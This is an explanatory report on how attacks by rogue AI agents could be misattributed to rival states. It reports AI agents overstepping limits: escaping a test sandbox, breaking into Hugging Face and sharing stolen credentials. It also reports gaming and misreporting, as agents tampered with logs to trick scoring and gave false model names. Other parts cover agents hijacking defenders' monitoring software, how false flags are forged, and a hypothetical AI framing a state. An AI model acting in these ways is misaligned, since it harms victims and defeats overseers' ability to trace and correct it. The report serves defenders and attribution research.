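# Misattribution of rogue AI activity to rival states during geopolitical tension

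## How attacks are blamed on someone, and how a rogue AI could be missed

Attribution means deciding who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. Governments depend on it before they prosecute, impose sanctions or retaliate. For computer attacks, it is specialised work that developed around human attackers such as spies, soldiers, criminals, activists and disgruntled employees. A rogue AI falls outside these categories because it is an AI system taking harmful actions that neither its operator (the organisation that runs the system and holds its logs) nor anyone else intended or controls. If a rogue AI broke into one state's network while that state was close to war with another, investigators might well blame the rival state.

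Suppose two countries are in a standoff over a stretch of sea. A software firm on another continent gives an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, the job of finding spare computing capacity. The agent rents a cheap server in the second country, finds a maintenance contractor's password in a leaked file, and uses it to log in to a power company in the first country. It copies files describing the grid's control system, switches off two substations while testing what its access allows, and deletes the logs of its first steps to free disk space. No person chose the power company as a target, and the firm has not yet noticed what its agent did. The power company's engineers can see only that an intruder used the contractor's password, connected through a rented server in the second country, copied the files and switched off the substations. Their government has been telling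 utilities for weeks to expect an attack of this kind.

The case is invented, but AI agents have attacked outside systems without instructions to do so, as in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) discusses. RAND, an American research organisation, used a far more violent version as a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, an unknown attacker had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, leaving 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned from the script that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Whether real investigators would reach that conclusion, and how soon, depends on how attribution works.

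### From forensics to motive

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American spy agencies. Its glossary *Cyber Threats to Elections* defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of a cyber operation. These are separate findings, and there can be good evidence of who carried out an operation but poor evidence of who sponsored it.

In their widely read paper *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2015) argue that investigators attribute attacks by reducing uncertainty on a technical, an operational and a strategic layer. In their model, how far investigators get depends partly on how much their government has at stake. They rejected the common view that attribution is a technical problem that forensics either solves or fails to solve.

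The technical question is how the intrusion happened. An inquiry usually starts from an indicator of compromise, which is a technical trace of an intrusion, such as a file, a network address or a stolen credential. Some indicators are single facts, like the address of the rented server. Others have to be computed. For example, an investigator can reduce a suspicious program to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compare it with those of known malicious programs. Patterns of behaviour can reveal the most about who the attacker is. Using a contractor's password, then copying files, then sending commands to substations may resemble what a known attacker has done before.

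On the operational layer, analysts try to work out what kind of operation they are looking at. They compare the forensic findings with other intelligence and the political context, and build competing hypotheses about how much preparation the intrusion needed, whether an insider helped, and whether it belongs to a longer campaign. Senior analysts and leaders then take up the strategic question of who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan give an example close to the substation case, in which a minor power cut might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. All three explanations, even the accident, assume that somebody was behind the intrusion.

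Logs can show how an intruder got in, but they rarely establish motive, so the conclusion that matters most to a head of government also depends most on assumption and judgement. Political context or intuition can also make investigators suspect an attack before there is any technical alarm, and Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and their managers may lean towards the findings they expect. At the power company, the expectation came several weeks before the technical evidence.

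Time and skill are also scarce. An organisation that sees little damage may never pay for a full investigation. In a serious crisis, political events can move faster than the forensic work. If a power cut happened during a standoff, for example, many investigators would be assigned to it, but they would have only a few days to work.

Attribution is still possible, as Rid and Buchanan argued. Capable states do identify attackers, because attackers make mistakes and because intelligence agencies can add intercepted conversations and human sources to the forensics. But intercepts help only when people gave orders to one another. In the substation case there is no conversation to intercept, and an analyst could take the silence as a clue that no state was involved or as a sign of a highly disciplined state operation.

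### Hacking groups and confidence levels

Investigators identify attackers largely by matching new incidents to old ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, government investigators examine the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), any malicious software, and the infrastructure behind the attack, and combine these with analysis of the attacker's likely intent. TTPs are the habits by which analysts recognise an attacker.

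When incidents share enough of these features, security companies treat them as the work of one advanced persistent threat (APT) group, a named, long-running hacking team that is usually tied to a state. This method works because such teams tend to keep their tactics, infrastructure and general choice of targets from one operation to the next. But the name labels a cluster of incidents, from which analysts infer the team. Rid and Buchanan found that companies and agencies with different methods define the limits of a campaign differently. ODNI advises its analysts to avoid the term "APT" and use "intrusion set", which means only a group of incidents with similar actors, methods or signatures. If an AI agent happened to use the same tools and the same cheap hosting company as a known group, analysts could place its activity in a cluster already associated with a hostile intelligence service.

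Agencies then grade their conclusions on two scales, likelihood and confidence, which outsiders often confuse. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines the terms for likelihood, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. A confidence level (high, moderate or low) rates the basis for the judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the soundness of the reasoning. An assessment of the substation attack might read: "The rival's military intelligence service likely carried out the intrusion. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the technical evidence fits earlier operations but no source reports an order." The standards require separate sentences for the two to prevent confusion.

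Readers conflate them anyway. A 2024 paper from the US government's National Intelligence University describes years of confusion among analysts and policymakers. Most agencies use the same three confidence levels and put source quality first, but they disagree about what else should count, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. Security companies have adapted the scale. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* associates high confidence with good, consistent reporting from several sources and few intelligence gaps.

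Analysts can attribute an attack with high confidence without having considered that a rogue AI carried it out. Five good sources may favour one hacking group over another but contain no evidence on whether a person was involved. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly where an improbable event could have a high impact. An AI acting on nobody's orders is such an event, but the standards only help if someone thinks to include it among the hypotheses.

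### The political decision to name a culprit

Even a firm finding does not oblige a government to accuse anyone. The Netherlands distinguishes technical from political attribution, in definitions reproduced by the research project EU Cyber Direct. Technical attribution is the factual investigation into possible perpetrators and how certainly they can be identified. Political attribution is the policy decision to ascribe an operation to an actor, publicly or otherwise. Many Western states insist that this decision is theirs alone. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, observes that finding the party "ultimately responsible" raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* adds that a government must weigh the wider geopolitical situation and its allies' positions before it speaks.

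Governments that publicly blame someone for an attack often reveal little of their reasoning. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that official accusations mention technical evidence only occasionally and rarely state a level of confidence or likelihood. Governments decide when attribution is, in Rid and Buchanan's phrase, "good enough for action". A government can therefore stay silent when its analysts are sure, or accuse a rival on evidence they consider weak, so accurate forensics alone do not prevent a wrong accusation.

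### The claim as a chain of five links

For a rogue AI's attack to end in harm between states, or in a response that misses the AI, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the AI's activity.
2. Investigators put it down to a deliberate human attacker.
3. They or their government settle on a rival state as that attacker.
4. The rival denies it, and the accusing government disbelieves the denial.
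5. The response harms the rival or neglects the AI.

The whole chain fails if any of its five links fails, but delaying the discovery of the AI takes only the first two. Once investigators have noticed the intrusion and attributed it to people, whether a foreign army or a gang of extortionists, they have stopped looking for an AI. To use invented numbers, if each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 17 per cent of the time and the first two 49 per cent. Real figures would differ from link to link, and a crisis could raise several of them together. For example, the hostility that makes a rival the obvious suspect also makes its denial harder to believe. A denial carries little information anyway, since a guilty state would issue one too.

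A rogue AI can also go undetected without any state being accused, if nobody notices its activity or engineers blame it on a faulty relay.

Existing practice is most clearly prone to error when analysts infer a human attacker from an intrusion. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the frameworks analysts use to profile attackers assume human motives, timescales and limits. An AI agent has no ideology or associates to trace. Investigators can at first trace it to the laboratory that built it and the setting where it was deployed, but that link weakens as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

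*Who Owns This Agent?* argues that an agent's actions are hard to trace to its operator because different parties hold the evidence that would connect the two. Agents also use much the same accounts and networks as people and produce much the same records. Investigators at a power company, for example, could do flawless work and still lack the logs held by a software firm. The paper grants that human attackers create this difficulty too, but says agents add speed, reach across many systems at once, and harm that no operator meant to cause.

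A server on a rival's soil should not be enough to blame the rival for an attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, for the view that tracing an operation to a government's own infrastructure is usually not enough evidence against that government. A cabinet under pressure may accept weaker evidence. Under the paper's legal analysis, if a rogue AI belonged to the rival's military cyber command, its attack would count as the state's own conduct, just as if a person had carried it out. Accusing the rival would then correctly assign responsibility but wrongly imply that the rival intended the attack, and a government deciding whether a war has started wants to know about intent.

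The final link matters because a rival state's attack and a rogue AI's attack call for conflicting responses. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought an attack from China would be an act of war, calling for moves to pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They thought a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and they saw no way to do both.

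### Deception and honest error

Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor, and it can happen even if a rogue AI doesn't try to deceive anyone. An AI that did try could stage a false flag, an operation that plants evidence pointing to someone else. It might leave a hostile group's tools behind, write its code comments in the rival's language and route its traffic through the rival's servers. This would be difficult, because the AI would have to identify whom the victim already suspects, know what that suspect's operations look like to an analyst, and imitate them without a slip. The false accusation would also have to serve the AI's own goal.

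Investigators can make an honest mistake without any of this. The agent at the power company chose its server on price, used a password because it worked and deleted logs because the disk was full. Rid and Buchanan advise that an attacker's efforts to cover its tracks can reveal sophistication and fear of reprisal. This is sound advice about people, but an investigator who applied it to the agent's deleted logs would mistake routine maintenance for the work of a professional intelligence service.

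An agent might hide its activity so that nobody interrupts its task, without trying to frame anyone else. Bollinger and colleagues think that more capable agents may learn to minimise their traces and disguise their activity as legitimate. They caution that words like "evading" and "pursuing" borrow from human psychology, and say they use them because they are convenient for analysts. The practical difference for investigators is whether the agent forged evidence or only removed it, because if it only removed evidence, the choice of culprit is still theirs.

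Whether an AI could frame a state and whether investigators could blame one by mistake are separate questions that need different evidence. The first depends on AI capabilities and becomes more pressing as systems improve, while the second depends mostly on investigators and would arise even with a fairly crude AI. The remedies also differ. Investigators could catch many honest errors by adding "an AI that nobody directed" to their list of hypotheses and asking AI companies for their logs in the first days. If an agent forges evidence, investigators would need records that the agent had no chance to alter.

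## What evidence an AI attacker leaves

Besides TTPs and infrastructure, investigators look at an attacker's language habits and working rhythm, according to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Analysts also ask whose interests an attack on those targets would serve. These clues are useful because people have habits, a native language, working hours and usually an employer. An AI agent has no native language or working hours, and thousands of unrelated users may run the same model, with the same habits.

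### Tools and infrastructure

Shared tools weakened attribution well before AI agents arrived. Criminals, security testers and several states' intelligence services use the same free or commercial attack software, so finding it on a network rules out almost nobody. Custom malware is better evidence, because a team that has spent months on a program tends to reuse it. An AI agent can write a small program that matches nothing in analysts' files and discard it after one job, or it can work entirely with free tools that dozens of groups also use.

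Analysts could also once use skill to narrow the list of suspects, since a long intrusion through several networks suggested a well-funded team. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents have sharply lowered the skill an attacker needs, which makes many more attackers possible. They add that an agent's choices are partly random and hard to explain afterwards. Two intrusions by the same agent could therefore differ enough for analysts to attribute them to different groups.

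The country a model comes from is weak evidence of its user's nationality. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the New York company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to investigate a break-in to its own systems. An attacker in any country could have used the same model.

Servers and accounts revealed little in that case either. Hugging Face saw thousands of actions from short-lived computing environments, with commands relayed through public web services. The agents also used other people's credentials. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack during an internal test, reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. If one of those users had worked at a research institute in a rival state, the login records would have pointed to that institute even if no one had planted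 evidence.

### Language, working hours, targets and motive

Comments in code, keyboard settings and clumsy phrases in phishing emails have helped analysts guess an attacker's native language. A language model can write fluently in dozens of languages, and which one it uses usually depends on its instructions or the text it is processing.

Models do have recognisable writing styles, though. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that required intruders to write short work notes, then compared the notes with samples from 15 models. Style alone identified the right model in 45 to 54 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy rose to at least 90 per cent when the decoys also asked the intruder to name its model. Agents gave at least one false name in 32 per cent of runs, so the names needed checking; most of the false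 ones were retired models or placeholders. One agent running on Grok-4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 41 names, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic models, although it had not been instructed to hide which model it was. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) finds further differences between agents in timing, network traffic and browser behaviour. But correctly identifying the product still leaves everyone who uses it as a suspect.

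Analysts also plot the times of an attacker's commands to estimate a time zone, but an agent works until its task ends or somebody stops it. The Hugging Face intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the victim's later report, gives Saturday 11 July as the busiest day. Activity at all hours suggests automation, but human attackers automate too, and some choose weekends because fewer defenders are at work. A short run could be more misleading, because five hours of activity can fall entirely within the working day of an uninvolved country.

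A group's targets are often the best guide to its sponsor. A group that spends years breaking into foreign ministries probably serves an intelligence service. But an AI agent may pick a target because it seems useful for a task unrelated to the victim. OpenAI's agents were trying to solve exercises in a test of hacking ability, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant material, including solutions. The victim could see only that an intruder had gone after internal datasets and credentials, as a spy or a thief would.

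An agent's motive is hard to infer even when it shows restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed, and that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. This was consistent with an agent cautiously mapping out what it could do. If investigators found the same record at a power company during a military standoff, they could read it as a rehearsal for sabotage.

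### One model playing five hacking groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single AI attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, could reproduce the TTPs of five APT groups. For each run, the researchers gave the model instructions based on one group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them.

The attacks ran on two cyber ranges, realistic practice networks isolated from the internet. One imitated a company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 between them. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start, and sessions lasted about six hours. Testing five profiles against two defender models on both ranges gave 20 experiments. The attacker took over between 2 and 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company range. On the other range,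 where barriers separated parts of the network, all ten attacks ended in containment or stalemate.

The main result is that, on the company range, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques an agent used also appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. This share is the agent's precision. Suppose an agent told to imitate group A uses ten techniques, and seven are in group A's profile. Its precision is 70 per cent, even if the profile contains another 40 techniques that the agent never used. If six of the ten are also in group B's profile, the agent would score 60 per cent as group B without having tried to imitate it.

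| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | In the group's official profile | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 21 | 55% |

These scores compare each agent with the group it was told to imitate, so they can't show that an analyst would choose that group over the other four. The profiles overlap. The paper's appendix lists three techniques as both documented and observed for APT28, APT29 and APT41: trying common passwords across many accounts, attacking internet-facing servers and reusing stolen password data. The researchers also graded the results against the same catalogue they used to write the instructions, so a high score partly measures how well the model followed instructions.

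The agents' shared behaviour is more relevant to a rogue AI, which would probably have no group to imitate. Balassone and colleagues report that the agents began the same way under every profile, by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company range, they took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to control other machines, a technique that none of the five profiles included. Differences between the groups appeared only late in successful attacks. The researchers conclude both that the imitations could pass for the real groups and that the agents' behaviour was too generic to tell the groups apart.

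Generic behaviour wouldn't support an accusation against any particular state. Investigators under pressure to name a state would have to rely on other evidence, or on the political situation. Generic behaviour could also help investigators. If agents keep making the same unusual move, defenders can learn to treat that move as a sign of an agent.

In the study, a language model drafted the account of each run from the logs, including the list of techniques, and a person checked it. No human analyst examined the traces and named the wrong culprit. A real inquiry would also have had more evidence than tactics, techniques and procedures. The agents used no custom malware, encrypted command channels or methods of destroying evidence, so an analyst who expected a Russian service to use its own malware would have had reason to doubt the match.

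All 20 runs used one attacker model, although a preliminary test with different agent software gave similar precision for APT28 and APT29. Most of the paper's authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent framework and one of the defender models, so they have a commercial interest in how capable such agents appear. The experiments support the modest claim that a match on TTPs alone is weak evidence that a particular group, or any person, directed an attack.

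### Language models as investigators

Defenders now use language models to read much of this evidence. At Hugging Face, models helped flag the intrusion and then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes agents that also link attacks to an actor or campaign.

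How well language models attribute attacks depends heavily on the test. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5 linked threats to the right actor 89 per cent of the time and to the right campaign 71 per cent. It scored 0.68 for detecting false flags, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. The models they studied sometimes treated widely available tools as evidence of a specific group, and an AI agent using free tools would make that mistake more likely.

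Results for older models were mixed. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o picked the right group from more than 150 in 63 per cent of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right country in 83 per cent. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o identified the actor 40 per cent of the time, and two smaller models specialised in security did so about 80 to 84 per cent of the time. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) used reports on 86 APT groups and, according to a summary by Balassone and colleagues, found that attribution was inconsistent and overconfident, especially where labelled examples were scarce.

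Newer models have not removed the uncertainty. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, report that GPT-5.4 scored 74 per cent on one attribution benchmark and 33 per cent on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86 and 47. When they compared similar tasks from different benchmarks, they traced most of the disagreement to scoring rules, such as whether another name for the same group counts as correct.

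In tests like *AURA*'s, the right answer is always a known group or country, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise an attack that a rogue AI carried out without orders. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) finds that models often flag harmless activity as an attack, apparently because they react to unusual names and high volumes. AI agents doing legitimate work can produce both.

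### What only the operator can see

Unlike a human attacker, an AI attacker can leave a record of its instructions, its written reasoning and each command it issues, if its operator logs them. If those logs are complete, they can show that nobody ordered the attack, which is very hard to establish from the victim's side.

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both possibilities implied a malicious user. OpenAI's records showed that an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, under test with some safeguards switched off, had got out of their isolated environment while trying to solve their exercises. The records included notes that agents had left for one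 another, such as requests for particular files.

OpenAI had these records but did not at first connect them with the break-in. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

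The match depended on two companies being willing to talk to each other. A power company and a software firm in mutually hostile countries might never do so, and the power company's government could dismiss the firm's logs as fabricated.

Logs also need checking for tampering by the agents. Three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the test's scoring system. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigators could begin only because OpenAI had already identified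 itself as the operator.

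## False-flag cyber operations and how they were exposed

Several state hacking teams have run false-flag operations, and investigators have reconstructed some of them in detail. These cases are the best available guide to what an AI would have to forge to frame a state and how long the forgery might go undetected.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website and Wi-Fi failed, and many spectators could not print their tickets. The program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords from each computer it reached and used them to spread to the next. It then ran a wiper, a component that erases files and stops computers from restarting. It also disabled the ski lifts at one resort hotel, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Kaspersky, a Russian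 security company, had access to one of the affected hotel servers.

North Korea was an easy suspect, and the malware, Olympic Destroyer, contained several links to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the American company Cisco, examined these links. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and an offshoot of Lazarus had used one called evtchk.bat when it attacked a bank in Bangladesh. The malware's wiper erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, a method Talos had otherwise seen only in a wiper from the same offshoot.

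Other clues implicated China and Russia. The Israeli company Intezer Labs found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a tool that the Chinese group APT3 used to steal passwords. It also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group. The worm spread much as NotPetya had in a destructive attack on Ukraine the year before, which US prosecutors later blamed on Russian officers. Microsoft's security team said it had found one of NotPetya's break-in methods in the code, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

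Talos thought all of these clues were weak. APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download for free, and security companies had already published the Lazarus wiper's file names and explained how it worked. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, declined to name a culprit because small overlaps in code connected the malware to too many unrelated groups.

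A less visible clue, in the malware's Rich header, was the most convincing. Microsoft's tools usually add this undocumented block of data when they build a Windows program. It lists the versions of the tools used and how many components each one contributed, so analysts can use it as a fingerprint of the developer's set-up. On 13 February, Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in known Lazarus malware and matched no other file the company had, clean or malicious.

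But Kaspersky showed in a second article that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the wiper. The header indicated that the developers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from 1998. However, the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and it started up with a routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When Kaspersky's researchers built a nearly identical program with Visual Studio 2010, they got a completely different header.

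The researchers also found a second copy of the wiper with what looked like its real header. The developers had compiled this copy at 10:42 GMT (7:42 p.m. in Korea) on the day of the attack and removed a 60-minute delay, so Kaspersky inferred that they were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. US prosecutors later said the hackers had released the wiper on one of the networks at 7:42 p.m. Korean time.

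Accounts differ on how close Kaspersky came to believing the forged header. The company later wrote that the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning", but ITWeb reported that its researchers had reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They reconsidered because other evidence did not fit. Lazarus protected its malicious components with passwords of more than 30 characters and kept those passwords out of the code, whereas Olympic Destroyer had the password "123" written into its code. The North Korean leader's sister had also attended the opening ceremony. These details were hardly proof, but they led the researchers to manually check the fingerprint that their software had scored as a perfect match.

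Proof of the forgery did not show who was responsible. Kaspersky traced one of the attackers' servers from Argentina to a Bulgarian reseller and a privacy service in Norway. A related web address led to a small network in Kazakhstan, but Kaspersky could trace the attackers no further. Their choice of services resembled earlier work by Sofacy, another name for the Russian group APT28. Kaspersky wondered whether Sofacy was responsible or was also being framed.

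US intelligence reached a conclusion sooner. About two weeks after the attack, the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018) reported that anonymous US officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said it had used North Korean internet addresses as part of the disguise. Outsiders could not check this because the evidence was classified, as Schneier (2018) pointed out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*. He also doubted the suggested motive, revenge for the ban on Russia's team over doping, because he thought a government that wanted revenge on the Olympics had little reason to blame North Korea.

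*United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment of six officers from GRU Unit 74455 made public that October, gives the fullest public account. Prosecutors alleged that in the months before the attack, the hackers had studied Lazarus's malware to mimic it, and that two named officers had written parts of Olympic Destroyer. They dated the start of preparations to 4 December 2017, the day before the Olympic authorities suspended Russia's committee, which fits the revenge theory only if the officers expected the ban. According to the indictment, the hackers logged in to a server in Moscow shortly after releasing the malware to look for news of the damage.

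The indictment is an accusation, but it gives specific people and dates that malware analysis could not have supplied. Kaspersky's comparison with Sofacy had pointed to the right intelligence service but probably the wrong unit, since researchers usually identify Unit 74455 as Sandworm, not Sofacy. The UK government (2020) added that the GRU had tried to pass as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones, so some of the links to China may have been deliberate.

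### Borrowed names, servers and words

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde's 12 channels off the air and posted threats on its social media pages under the name "Cyber Caliphate". Islamist gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* three months earlier, and French authorities at first believed this was also terrorism, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. However, the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* reports that the French cyber agency advised the broadcaster's director-general, Yves Bigot, to say only that the messages claimed to come from Islamic State.

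By June, technical evidence had shifted investigators' suspicion towards Russia. The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015) reports that the Cyber Caliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses and a name server with APT28, and that two security companies recognised APT28's malware in a sample from the station. One of them, FireEye, also said that someone had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during Moscow working hours. A careful forger could have faked the keyboard and the hours, so the shared servers were better evidence. But the other company, Trend Micro, thought Russian hackers and real Islamic State sympathisers might both have been inside the network.

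Bigot told the BBC that investigators could not establish why the attackers chose TV5Monde or who had ordered and paid for the attack. The French government publicly blamed the GRU in April 2025, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

Russian officers have also posed as ordinary criminals, using malware whose behaviour contradicted its ransom notes. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but according to the 2020 indictment, its makers could not have restored the files of anyone who paid. Legal Newsline reports similar charges over attacks on Ukraine in 2022, in which GRU officers allegedly demanded bitcoin for data they knew they had destroyed.

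Turla, a hacking group that analysts widely associate with Russia, took over an Iranian group's tools and servers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had described two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, in advisories in late 2017 and early 2018. In October 2019 the NCSC and the US National Security Agency concluded in a joint advisory that both were "very likely Iranian in origin" (NSA, 2019). Turla had broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied its victim lists, passwords and tool code. It then sent its own malware to victims through the Iranians' control servers. It also scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for backdoors that the Iranians had left on other people's networks.

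The attack would have looked Iranian to a victim, according to the NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*. The agencies distinguished Turla from the Iranian group by comparing many victims. In some cases, a program had been installed from an address associated with the Iranians, and servers already known to belong to Turla had later connected to it. An investigator with only one victim's records might never have noticed that a different group had started using the program.

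It is debatable whether this was a false flag. Turla may have wanted Iran to take the blame, or it may just have wanted access that someone else had already gained. The joint advisory says that Turla was pursuing its own intelligence goals and doesn't say that it meant to frame anyone. An AI agent looking for an easy way into a network could use a state group's backdoor for the same practical reason. That would be difficult to do by accident, though, because the Iranian backdoors accepted only commands with the right cryptographic keys.

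The Lazarus hackers pretended to be Russian in 2017, a year before Russian officers imitated them. On 3 February 2017, Polish researchers reported attacks on more than 20 of the country's commercial banks. According to a list in Security Affairs, the malware used Russian words in Latin letters as commands, including "nachalo" (beginning) to start a session and "vykhodit" (to exit) to end one. Sergei Shevchenko, a Russian-speaking analyst at the British defence company BAE Systems, found words that no native speaker would have used, according to IT Security Guru's *Malware Used to Attack Polish Banks Contained False Flags Blaming Russian Hackers* (2017). Analysts thought the hackers had used an online translator.

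This decoy seems to have fooled very few people. BAE Systems' *Lazarus & Watering-hole Attacks* (2017) connected the attacks with Lazarus while the decoy was still in place, eight days before the report on the Russian words.

### The dispute over Marble

On 31 March 2017, WikiLeaks published 676 files of source code for Marble, a tool it said the CIA used to stop investigators from tracing malware to the agency. The CIA would not confirm that the files were genuine, according to FCW's *WikiLeaks exposes more alleged CIA cyber tools* (2017). Marble scrambles the readable text inside a program, such as error messages, which analysts often search for clues. It came with test samples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi.

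In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, WikiLeaks argued that these samples would permit a double bluff. The CIA could write malware that appeared to come from a Chinese speaker, then add signs of an attempt to hide the Chinese. Investigators who found those signs would trust the false clue even more.

Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker who runs a security company, disagreed. He told reporters that the samples were there to check that Marble could hide text in those languages, and that anyone framing China would leave the Chinese text in plain view (NDTV, 2017). This doesn't fully answer WikiLeaks, whose scenario depends on investigators finding something half-hidden. Jonathan Nichols, another security researcher, told CyberScoop that Marble scrambled text in a pattern that analysts could detect and reverse, so an agency planning a false flag would be safer hiring programmers who spoke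 the language. The foreign text in the samples was also clumsy.

The files show that Marble could hide a program's origin. WikiLeaks said the tool would allow false flags, but did not identify an operation in which the CIA had used it to frame anyone. The Intercept (2017) had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier batch of leaked CIA files, which described the agency reusing foreign hacking code to save time.

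### Cheap clues and expensive ones

| Case | First suspects | What exposed the deception | Time to public exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV5Monde | Islamic State | Servers and malware shared with APT28 | 2 months |
| Lazarus in Polish banks | Russian speakers, if the decoy had worked | Mangled Russian | 18 days after the attacks became public |
| Olympic Destroyer | North Korea, China and Russia | A file header that did not fit the code | 27 days |
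| Turla | Iran, from a victim's viewpoint | Comparison of many victims and servers | About 2 years after the first British advisory |

The planted clues were easy to add. A slogan, a file name or half a dozen Russian words takes minutes, and even the forged header was only a few lines of copied data. It is much harder to make everything else agree with the clue, and investigators need to find only one mismatch. The forger has to match the rest of the code, the servers, the choice of target and the supposed culprit's interests, and has to guess what intelligence agencies can see from inside other countries' networks.

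The forger also has to judge how well to hide the clue, because analysts may suspect it was planted if it is too obvious or miss it if it is too obscure. Kaspersky called planting the Rich header a gamble that some researcher would find it and use it for attribution.

Investigators who find that one clue is false tend to trust whatever contradicts it. In the TV5Monde case, the Cyrillic keyboard was persuasive partly because investigators found it beneath a crude jihadist disguise. A patient attacker could plant both a crude disguise and a subtler false clue for investigators to believe once they saw through it, which is close to what WikiLeaks imagined. Servers and malware with a long history are harder to plant, although Turla managed to use another group's.

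Exposure also came too slowly to help in a fast crisis. States have staged incidents before wars because the first account can be enough. Recorded Future took five days and American officials took two weeks, which was faster, but Recorded Future only raised doubts and the officials made an accusation that no outsider could verify.

### The false flags nobody has found

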